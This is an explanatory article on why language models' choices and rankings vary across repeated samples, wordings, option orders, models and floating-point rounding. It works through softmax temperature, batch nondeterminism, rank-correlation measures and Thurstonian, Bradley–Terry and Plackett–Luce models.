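# How AI systems' rankings of options vary across repeated samples and deliberation steps

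## What it means for an AI system's ranking of options to vary

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. People now ask these models to make choices, such as which of two patients a hospital should treat first, which name suits a child, or which joke is funnier. A researcher can use the answers to build an option ranking, which orders the options from most to least chosen. That ranking may differ on a second try. The software usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can answer the same question with A once and B a minute later. Rewording the question can also change the answer, as can the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

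The choice probability of an option is the share of repeated samples in which the model picks it under fixed conditions. A single answer is one draw from those probabilities, so answers can differ even when the probabilities stay the same. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a user receives only one sampled response, whereas a study of preferences usually reports an aggregate over many. They use "preference" to mean that the choices look as if an ordering had produced them, which implies nothing about inner experience.

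### Getting a ranking out of a model

Many studies make the model choose between two options at a time. In a bare version of the prompt from *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the model reads descriptions of two states of the world, labeled Option A and Option B, and must reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. In a larger study, Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) four sets of 50 items, or 1,225 pairs per set. They showed each pair in four wordings and both orders, with random labels in place of A and B. One can then rank the options by Borda count, which is an option's average share of wins over all its opponents.

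Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, have models compare options in pairs because models are sensitive to the order and length of a list, which makes rankings of long lists unreliable. Pairs also keep each judgement simple and the prompt short. However, the answers can form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They rightly treat circles within a run as separate from variation between runs. For example, a program that shuffles the options at the start of each run and answers every pair by the shuffled order never produces a circle, but its ranking changes from run to run. In their tests on homelessness services and emergency triage, Llama gave the fewest circles of the three models and Qwen the most repeatable rankings.

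A pairwise question can also be abstract or concrete. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that uses both kinds to rank 16 values. One part consists of direct questions about which of two values is more important. The other presents 3,000 dilemmas, counts each chosen action as a win for the values behind it, and converts the wins into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Each part ranks the values from 1 to 16, and the two rankings may disagree even without randomness because they come from different questions.

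Asking for the whole ordering at once takes fewer calls. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports on models that had to return a ranked list of 20 genes. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models write down a probability for each of 300 airports as a traveller's destination. Their pilot shows how much the form of the question matters. They asked Llama 3.3 70B 300 separate times for one destination from Indianapolis. At a low temperature, every answer was Chicago O'Hare. At a high temperature, 97% were O'Hare and the rest were Chicago Midway. When they asked the same model for a full distribution, a single reply covered about 35 airports. Huang and colleagues take the stated distribution to express the model's beliefs. A more cautious reading is that it is one more text the model has written, and that it does not predict how often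 two users who ask for a single destination will get different ones. The 300 separate calls are the relevant evidence for that.

For a question with lettered options, one call can replace hundreds of repeated samples if the model exposes the probability it gives to "A" or "B" as the first token of its reply. Not all models do. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could use these probabilities for open models and in part for GPT-4o, but not for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models in its comparison. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the probabilities can mislead. The reply may open with "I believe" and give the letter later, or it may open with "A" as an English article, as in "A possible answer could be C". Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is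 C*, found that the first-token rankings of instruction-tuned models often did not match the text the models went on to write. The mismatch persisted when prompts forced the reply to start with an option letter.

In the last method, the model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. The second prompt in *Incoherent Values?* invites the model to take its time and then finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", and a script extracts the letter. Each run reaches its answer through different text, so no single token's distribution now contains the choice probability. The only general way to estimate it is to run the question many times and count how often the model chooses each option.

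### Logits, softmax and temperature

Before each token, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user or the provider sets.

Take three options, A, B and C, with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87. Dividing each by the sum gives choice probabilities of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Two independent draws match if both are A, both B or both C, and the chance of that is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.46. The draws therefore differ 54% of the time. In general,

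$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

gives the disagreement between two draws. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher temperature.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 62% |

A leads at every temperature, followed by B and then C. Temperature changes only how often the draws depart from that order. A study that reports A as this model's favourite would be correct in all three rows, but at temperature 1 about 43% of users would receive B or C. At temperature 0 the formula no longer applies, and the software takes the highest logit instead of drawing at random, though the hardware can still cause a little variation.

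The result about order holds for a single token, but it can fail when the model reasons first, because temperature then affects every token it generates. Suppose a chain of thought can open in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that the most likely opening always leads to B and the other two to A. At temperature 1, the model answers A in 60% of runs. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely opening and so answers B.

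### Four kinds of change

When the same model gives different answers to the same prompt under the same settings, the difference comes only from random sampling. Averaging more samples reduces this pure sampling noise, and the average approaches the model's choice probabilities. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the noise as the standard deviation of a model's answers across 10 random seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator.

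Rewording a question or reordering its options, unlike repeating it, creates a new input with its own choice probabilities. In *When Stability Fails*, two similar wordings each produced highly stable gene lists on repeated runs, but for some models the two lists had few genes in common. Testing only one wording would have made such a model look reliable. The order of options can also change the results. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of first names, using 50 near-identical wordings and both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for the other four. Repeating the question in one fixed order would not reveal this position bias.

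*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* runs 30 variants of each prompt at temperature 0 to separate the effect of wording from that of random sampling. This design is sensible, but when the options are discrete, the answer shows only which one is most probable. With two options, a rewording that lowers A's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the answer, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer unchanged. Sampling each wording many times takes more compute but avoids exaggerating the first change and missing the second.

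The favoured option can also change within one run. The model computes each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so the probability that the run will end in A rises and falls as the chain of thought grows. If half of all possible chains bring A to 0.9 just before the answer and the other half bring it to 0.3, A's choice probability over complete runs is 0.6, although no run is at 0.6 just before its answer. Chance affects which chain the model writes, but the move from 0.6 to 0.9 is a response to new text, so it would be a mistake to treat it as noise.

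Finally, the model itself may differ, including when a new version runs under an old name. Huang and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the airport task, using 20 invented travellers. The 70B and 405B models ranked the same destination first in 30% of cases, and the 70B and 8B models did so in 5%. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 travellers, but both are far from full agreement.

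*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these sources of variation. The researchers asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 samples for each combination. They then split the variance in scores into effects of the model, the prompt and the particular pairing of the two, plus the remaining variation between samples. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36%, the pairing for 12% and resampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt's share fell to 4% and resampling's rose to 34%. These are scores for creative writing, not rankings, and the prompts ranged from a few typing errors to a creative persona, so the prompt's share doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone. Haase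 and colleagues warn that a study with one sample per prompt cannot separate the prompt's effect from random variation between samples, and this applies to rankings too.

### Measures of agreement

The disagreement $D$ suits single choices. For full rankings, the simplest measure is agreement on the top option, the share of pairs of runs that rank the same option first. To compare the top five options, Huang and colleagues use the Jaccard index, the number of options that two top-five sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is 0.67 when two sets share four of their five options. It averaged 0.93 at temperature 0.2 and 0.81 at temperature 1.

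Rank correlations take in the whole order. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of options and asks whether both rankings put the two in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant one):

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and Pokharel and colleagues use it in just this way, as agreement between independent runs. *Enforcing Katz and PageRank Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2024) works through a case with ten items in which three pairs of neighbours have traded places. Of the 45 pairs 42 are concordant and 3 discordant, so tau is 0.87. Spearman's rho starts from the difference $d$ between an option's two positions. Without ties,

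$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Squaring makes one large move count for more than several small ones.

Neither coefficient gives first place any special weight. *Enforcing Katz and PageRank Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* notes that Kendall's tau treats every mismatch equally, wherever it falls in the ranking. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) criticizes standard rank correlations in general for the same reason and proposes a weighted one. The next table shows the consequence by comparing three rankings of five options with the order A, B, C, D, E.

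| Other ranking | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Same first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |
| A, B, C, E, D | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| A, E, D, C, B | −0.2 | 0 | Yes |

The top two rows have the same correlation, but a user who acts only on the first choice gets a different recommendation in only one of them. In the bottom row the correlation is zero, yet that user still gets the same recommendation. The correlation is a better guide for a caseworker who has to work down the whole list, because changes below the first choice affect her too.

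## Why the same question gets different answers, and by how much

Random token sampling, numerical rounding, the presentation of the options and the choice of model can each change the answer to what a user would consider the same question. Most studies measure only one or two of these causes, and they use different tasks and units, so comparing their figures requires care.

### Random draws of tokens

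Because a model computes each token from everything before it, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is token number $t$. The first token appears in every later factor, so two runs that differ at the first token draw the rest of the reply from different distributions.

Suppose a model has to recommend either laptop A, which is light, or laptop B, which is cheap. Its reply opens with "Portability" in 60% of runs and with "Price" in 40%. It recommends A 90% of the time after "Portability" but only 20% of the time after "Price". Overall, it recommends A in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of runs, so two runs recommend different laptops 47% of the time. Fixing the opening word would lower that rate to 18% for "Portability" and 32% for "Price", or 24% on average when weighted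 by how often each word occurs. The opening word therefore accounts for about half of the disagreement, and random variation in the rest of the reply accounts for the other half.

Most tokens have much less influence than that, but small differences still add up over a long reply. If two runs that have matched so far have a 2% chance of diverging at each token, only 13% of pairs still match after 100 tokens and fewer than 2% after 200. Many of the pairs that diverge will still recommend the same laptop. Counting distinct texts therefore overstates how much the choice varies, so a study of rankings has to extract the chosen option from each reply before comparing.

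Random draws change the choice more often when the model divides its probability more evenly. In the airport pilot by Huang and colleagues, 97% of high-temperature answers named the same airport, so two of those answers would differ about 6% of the time. With two options, random draws alone can make answers differ at most half the time, because the probability of disagreement is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, and this peaks at $p = 0.5$. This ceiling helps distinguish noise from other causes of disagreement.

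A fixed seed should remove the randomness of sampling, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it does not address numerical differences between runs, which need a separate remedy. In a common sampling method, the software generates a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it. If A has probability 0.57 and B has 0.35, any number below 0.57 gives A, and any number from there up to 0.92 gives B. A seed makes the sequence of numbers the same on every run, but numerical differences can still change the probabilities. If the generated number is 0.5700 and A's probability changes from 0.5701 to 0.5699, the seeded run returns B instead of A.

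### Rounding and server load

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 to 100, then gets 100 again after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrated the effect with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums, all of them tiny.

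A model's logits come from a great many such sums, so a new order of addition can shift them slightly. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that a popular explanation for why the order would change is mostly wrong for language models. The explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. The lab's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result down to the last bit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that no token changed when whole models ran twice on the same text, processed alone each time.

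The number of other requests on the server varies. To save time, a server groups requests from several users into a batch and processes them together. The GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide up sums differently depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each processor core can add all the numbers for one request in order. In a small batch, some cores would stand idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. The numbers for the same request may therefore be added in a different order on a quiet server than on a busy one. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the answer still depends on the server's load, which the user can't see or control.

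Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so at least 92% of pairs of replies differed. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, which concerns Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The researchers then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

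Changing the kernels alone removed the variation, which is strong evidence that they caused it. The result is weaker evidence about choices, because nobody asked the model to choose anything and the outputs first differed in which of two correct descriptions of the same place they gave.

Making replies identical slows the server down. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with the standard software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42, still about 60% longer than the standard software. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reduces the extra work by recomputing only the tokens at risk of changing. Rechecking 19% of tokens restored identical replies on Llama-3.1-8B, but a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek needed checks on half of its tokens.

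Their method works because rounding seldom has the chance to change a token. Let $g$ be the gap between the two highest logits, and suppose rounding moves each logit by at most $\varepsilon$. At temperature 0, the leader can lose its place only if

$$g \le 2\varepsilon$$

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by comparing 32,640 next-token predictions made alone with the same predictions made in a batch of 32. They used float16, which stores each number in 16 bits. The leading token changed 62 times, always when the gap was below 0.05. Such near ties made up only 4% of the predictions.

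The number format makes a large difference. In another comparison on the same model, the leading token changed 45 times in float16, 320 times in bfloat16 and never in float32. In bfloat16, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap were at most 0.375. Bfloat16, which is common in commercial use, has 16 bits like float16 but keeps fewer significant digits. Float32 keeps many more digits but roughly doubles the memory and computation.

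These gaps are easier to judge as probabilities. If a model answers with one of two letters, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to a split of about 51 to 49 at temperature 1, and a gap of 0.375 to about 59 to 41. Rounding at the answer token can therefore reverse a close choice, but will hardly ever reverse one the model would make 90% of the time.

A rounding error can also change the answer indirectly, by changing an earlier token. Chu and colleagues measured how often batching changes a token while the text still matches the reference, and found rates of 0.3% to 1.3% across five open-weight models. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%. At that rate, 62% of 200-token replies would contain at least one such change if the changes were independent. On that model, correcting an average of one token per reply was enough to make the whole text match the reference, so nearly all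 the later differences followed from a single change. When a model reasons before it answers, there are therefore hundreds of tokens at which a rounding error could change the rest of its reasoning. Neither study measured how often this changes the model's final choice.

Near ties do not explain all the variation. For the Llama and Qwen models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates, but for the distilled reasoning model, about 10% of replacements ranked below fiftieth, far too low for a near tie. This matters for research on deliberation because reasoning models write the longest replies.

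Above temperature 0, rounding changes the probabilities the model samples from. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models 50 times each on several kinds of accelerator. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax function explains the pattern. With two tokens at temperature 1, a small change in the logit gap changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. A 0.1 increase in the gap raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.525 but one of 0.990 only to 0.991.

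These shifts seem to have little effect on how often choices disagree at temperatures above 0, though Fu and colleagues expect them to have a real effect on text. Suppose rounding randomly gives A a probability of 0.52 in half of all calls and 0.48 in the other half. Two calls then disagree 50% of the time, as often as if the probability were always 0.50. When each call draws its tokens independently, rounding adds disagreement only if it moves the average probability, and none of these experiments suggests that it moves it far.

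A test at temperature 0 can miss nondeterminism that appears at other batch sizes or text lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 disturbed the logit gap at about 54% of steps, but a batch of 32 disturbed none. At 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect, so a researcher who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that the system is deterministic.

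### Order, labels and wording

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of option order. Thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The 960 prompts for each model varied the time horizon (nine lengths, or none), the size of the reward (three), the framing (eight), the style of label (two) and the order of the options (two). The time horizon is the deadline by which the outcome has to count. When it is one, two or five years, only the six-month payment can arrive in time, so the question has a right answer.

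Order stability here is the share of prompt pairs in which a model picks the same option in both orders. The table shows this share for four of the models.

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 31% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
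| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

If order had no effect, both answers in a pair would be independent draws with the same probability $p$ of picking a given option. They would agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never below one half, so random draws alone cannot explain the two Qwen models' agreement rates below 50%. At two years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reversed its choice every time the order changed, and so picked the long-term option in exactly half of its answers. That even split makes the model look undecided, although its answer is almost certain in advance for a user who sees only one order.

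Figures above 50% are harder to interpret because each model answered each prompt only once. GPT-5.4 chose the long-term option 82% of the time at the 50-year horizon. Random draws with that probability would agree in about 70% of pairs, close to the 73% in the table. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the drop to order, but ruling out chance would require repeated samples of each prompt.

Some commercial models also have large order effects. With no time horizon, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the long-term option 100% of the time when it came second and 23% of the time when it came first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94% and 17%. Both differences are 77 percentage points, so swapping the order must have changed the choice in at least 77% of pairs, which puts order stability at 23% or lower. Averaging over both orders would give Haiku a mild long-term preference of 62%, although it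 mostly picked whichever option came second. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the long-term option 96% and 92% of the time in the two orders, so its preference hardly depended on position.

The direction of the bias can change with the task. Haiku 4.5 picked the second option in nearly 90% of these investment choices but favoured the first in the test of names by Blumer and colleagues. A correction estimated on names could therefore worsen the bias on investments, so it is safer to present both orders in every new task.

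Changing the option labels affected answers less than changing the order of the options. Replacing a and b with x and y left nearly all answers unchanged at horizons of six months and ten years, but changed more of them for several model families at horizons between one and five years. Relabeling barely affected the answers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model with the worst order effects. The effect of scenario framing varied more across models, shifting the long-term share by more than 20 percentage points for some and barely changing it for others.

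But several of those framings do more than rephrase the question. One stresses long-term thinking, and a model that then chooses the long-term option is following the prompt. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) has the same problem. It compares the general principles that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash endorsed with their choices in specific scenarios. The probability of following a principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues conclude that a minor change in prompt format can often reverse a choice, but the 0.37 is not an estimate of the effect of wording, because one of the comparisons also changes the moral question. It first asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then describes a car that must hit either five pedestrians or two other people. The second death is morally relevant, so a person could change their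 answer without being inconsistent.

Huang and colleagues used five paraphrases with the same meaning and, separately, 15 random orders of their list of 300 airports. The number of destinations in a model's stated distribution varied by about 15% between paraphrases and 13% between orders, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Those figures describe the shape of the distribution, which can stay the same while the airports in it change places. For rankings, it is more useful to count how often each airport made the top five. O'Hare, the favourite, did so in all 15 orders, Dallas/Fort Worth in 14, Orlando in 12, Los Angeles in 11 and Denver in 10.

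Adding or removing options also changes how a question is presented. In *Inclusion-of-Thoughts*, Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, removed each model's first choice to find its second, and then asked again with only those two options. In one example, a model first judged that humans would survive more easily in a cave than in a town, but reversed its answer when only those two options remained. On a set of elementary science questions, the procedure raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 89% to 93%. These questions have right answers, and the models also had an extra chance to reason, so the gain isn't due only to the shorter list.

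The order in which products are listed can affect which one an AI agent buys. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested agents that choose one of eight products and used the results to estimate what they would choose if the products differed only in their place in the list. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the product in eighth place 4.1% of the time, but nearly 30% of the time if it were moved to first place. An agent without position bias would pick each place 12.5% of the time. The experiment used text listings without images, so web page layout cannot explain the result. The size of the position effect differed considerably in other models.

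*BiasBusters* (2025) tests how agents select software tools, using ten groups of five interchangeable tools and 100 requests per group. Earlier work had found that models prefer tools that appear early in the prompt, so the experiments run each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool occupies each position once. Rotation balances position but mostly keeps the same neighbours together, so it would not remove any effect of which tool follows which. Outside the experiment, an agent gets the list in only one order, and whoever sorts it can influence which tool the agent picks.

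Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and there are few comparable measurements of shopping and tool selection for the frontier models of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 differ in whether they have a strong position bias on a simple choice between two options, which gives little basis for predicting how their successors will behave when they shop.

### The choice of model

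Huang and colleagues asked nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to state probabilities for travellers' destinations, repeating each prompt up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. The leading destinations stabilized quickly. For a traveller from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B named 19 destinations in its first reply and 32 over 20 replies, with few new ones after the third. Across four departure airports, 36 of 74 pairs of replies had exactly the same top five. Most of the remaining variation was among unlikely destinations. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B varied much more, naming 100 destinations over 20 replies.

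Agreement between models was far lower. Llama 70B and 405B did not produce an identical top five for any of 20 invented travellers. To compare whole distributions, Huang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The measure of difference between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 0.69 when they share no options. The 70B and 405B models differed by 0.36 on average. This is clearly more than the difference between two replies from the same model, which was 0.17 for the 70B and 0.15 for the 405B.

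The same does not hold for the 8B model. It differed from the 70B by 0.47 and from the 405B by 0.50, which Huang and colleagues present as the strongest disagreement between sizes. But two of the 8B model's replies differed by 0.48, and the comparison between sizes used only one of its replies per traveller. The 0.48 comes from a separate experiment, but it suggests that the 8B model disagrees with the larger models about as much as it disagrees with itself. Averaging many replies for each traveller would show how much of the 0.47 reflects a consistent difference between the models.

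Differences in answer format and prompt wording can also inflate disagreement between models. Qwen3-235B and Mistral-Small-24B often wrote out an airport's name where other models gave its three-letter code, so models with different formats appeared to share no destinations until Huang and colleagues converted the names. Mistral-Small-24B also tended to reply with a request for clarification. The researchers added a sentence about scientific research to its prompt and needed 179 attempts to collect 20 usable answers. Any difference between its answers and the other models' is partly due to the changed prompt.

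The figures from Huang and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the choice of model influences the outcome more than the wording of the prompt. Describing a traveller moved the distribution by 0.13. Changing the traveller's education moved it by 0.26, the type of departure airport by 0.31, and the traveller's age by 0.33. These changes give the model new facts, and older travellers may well go to different places. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the range for age overlaps with the range for the difference between the 70B and 405B models. When they compared the Llama sizes in a single setting, as they did for the other families, the divergences fell to between 0.17 and 0.33. There is no published figure on this scale for paraphrases, the only changes purely to wording.

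The investment choices show a clearer difference between models. With a two-year horizon, Qwen3-4B chose the payment that could not arrive in time in 82% of cases, GPT-5.4 did so in 1%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, averaged across both orders, both label styles and all eight framings. Size alone does not explain such differences. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 have the same number of parameters but different training, and their order stability at that horizon was 65% for the first and 0% for the second.

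### Comparing the four causes

We can put some of these results on a common scale by asking how often two answers would differ if only one thing changed between them.

| What changes | How often two answers differ | Task and model |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 6% | One airport at high temperature, Llama 3.3 70B (Huang and colleagues) |
| Batch size, at temperature 0 | 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens; effect on choices unknown | Mathematics and programming, five open-weight models (Chu and colleagues) |
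| Order of two options | 8% for Claude Opus 4.7; at least 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5 | Investment with no time horizon (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) |
| Model | 70% | Most likely airport, Llama 70B and 405B (Huang and colleagues) |

The table does not rank the causes, because the tests and measures differed. The airport model had 300 options and one overwhelming favourite, while the investment models had two options. The figure for batch size counts tokens. The last two rows may also include some random variation, because the researchers compared single replies.

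On any task with two options, random draws can make repeated answers differ at most half the time, whereas reordering the options or switching models can reverse every answer. For a one-letter answer at temperature 0, rounding matters only when the model gives the top options nearly equal probabilities. Random draws at temperature 1 can change any answer to which the model gives a probability below 1, and they do so more often when the options' probabilities are closer. Rounding is therefore the smallest of the four causes of variation in short answers. For long chains of thought at temperature 0, it is the only cause left once the prompt and model are fixed, and its effect on the final choice is still unknown.

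To rank the causes, a study would have to vary them in combination. It would give several models the same choices, with several paraphrases and both option orders for each, and record the chosen option over many samples at the temperature users normally get. Haase and colleagues used such a design, but for creative tasks rather than choices. Measuring the effect of rounding would take a second set of runs at temperature 0, with and without batch-invariant kernels. Outside researchers can do that only with open-weight models, because the companies that serve closed models control the batch size and kernels.

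## Models with one ranking and random error

The simplest explanation for varying answers is that a system has a single ranking and makes random errors in applying it. Psychologists and economists built such models for people, who also answer the same question differently at different times. Researchers now fit these models to language models' answers, usually to turn thousands of pairwise comparisons into one score per option.

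### Fixed scores plus noise

In a random utility model, each option $i$ has a fixed score $u_i$. Every occasion adds a new random error $\varepsilon_i$, and the option with the highest total wins:

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad P(i) = P(U_i > U_j \text{ for every } j \neq i)$$

The fixed scores define the ranking, and the errors account for departures from it. The formula for the choice probabilities depends on how the errors are distributed.

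The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes normal errors. The total for option $x$ then has a mean $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. If the errors are independent, the difference between two totals is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Option $x$ wins when this difference is above zero, so

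$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

$\Phi(d)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. If A's mean is one unit above B's and both standard deviations are 1, A ranks above B 76% of the time. With the same means, raising B's standard deviation to 3 reduces that to 62%.

Unequal variances can make the results depend on how many options the question includes. For example, if A and B both have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and C has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, then C loses to each of them in pairs about 53% of the time. In a choice among all three, C wins 47% of the time and A and B win about 27% each. C would therefore rank last by pairwise comparisons but first by number of first choices.

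The Bradley–Terry model follows from a different error, the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. For option $i$ to win with a total of $x$, every other total must be below $x$. Multiplying the density of $i$'s total by those probabilities and integrating over $x$ gives

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u_i - x} \exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{u_j}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

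The substitution $t = e^{-x}$ solves the integral. With only two options, the result is the formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{u_x}}{e^{u_x}+e^{u_y}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_x-u_y)}}$$

Score differences add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, A should beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

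Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose A beats B 76% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts that A beats C 92% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 91%. Separating those predictions would take more than 2,000 samples comparing A with C. The choice of formula therefore matters less than the shared assumptions that each option has one fixed score and that every comparison has new, independent error.

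The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to full orderings. It fills first place using the formula for $P(i)$, removes the winner, and applies the formula again to the options that remain. For three options,

$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}+e^{u_C}} \times \frac{e^{u_B}}{e^{u_B}+e^{u_C}}$$

Adding independent Gumbel errors to all the scores and sorting the totals gives the same probabilities. The model assumes that removing an option doesn't change the scores of the remaining ones. A language model that writes a ranked list may break that assumption, because it computes new logits after every item.

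### Temperature as Gumbel noise

The softmax formula is the formula for $P(i)$ with $u_i = z_i/T$. Multiplying every total by $T$ does not change which one is largest, so drawing a token at temperature $T$ is equivalent to computing

$$\arg\max_i \,(z_i + T\,G_i)$$

where each $G_i$ is an independent Gumbel error. For a one-token answer, the random utility model is thus an exact description of the draw. The logits are the fixed scores, and the temperature sets the size of the errors. If the software discards unlikely tokens before drawing, the same holds for the tokens it keeps.

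In the earlier example, A, B and C have logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. A computer can make a Gumbel error from a random number $v$ between 0 and 1 by calculating $-\ln(-\ln v)$. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the errors are −0.19, 0.67 and 0.37. At temperature 1, adding these to the logits gives totals of 1.81, 2.17 and 0.37, so B wins. At temperature 0.5, the same errors are halved, so the totals are 1.91, 1.84 and 0.18, and A wins.

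The equivalence breaks down when the model reasons before it answers, because the choice probability is then an average over all possible chains of thought $r$:

$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r)$$

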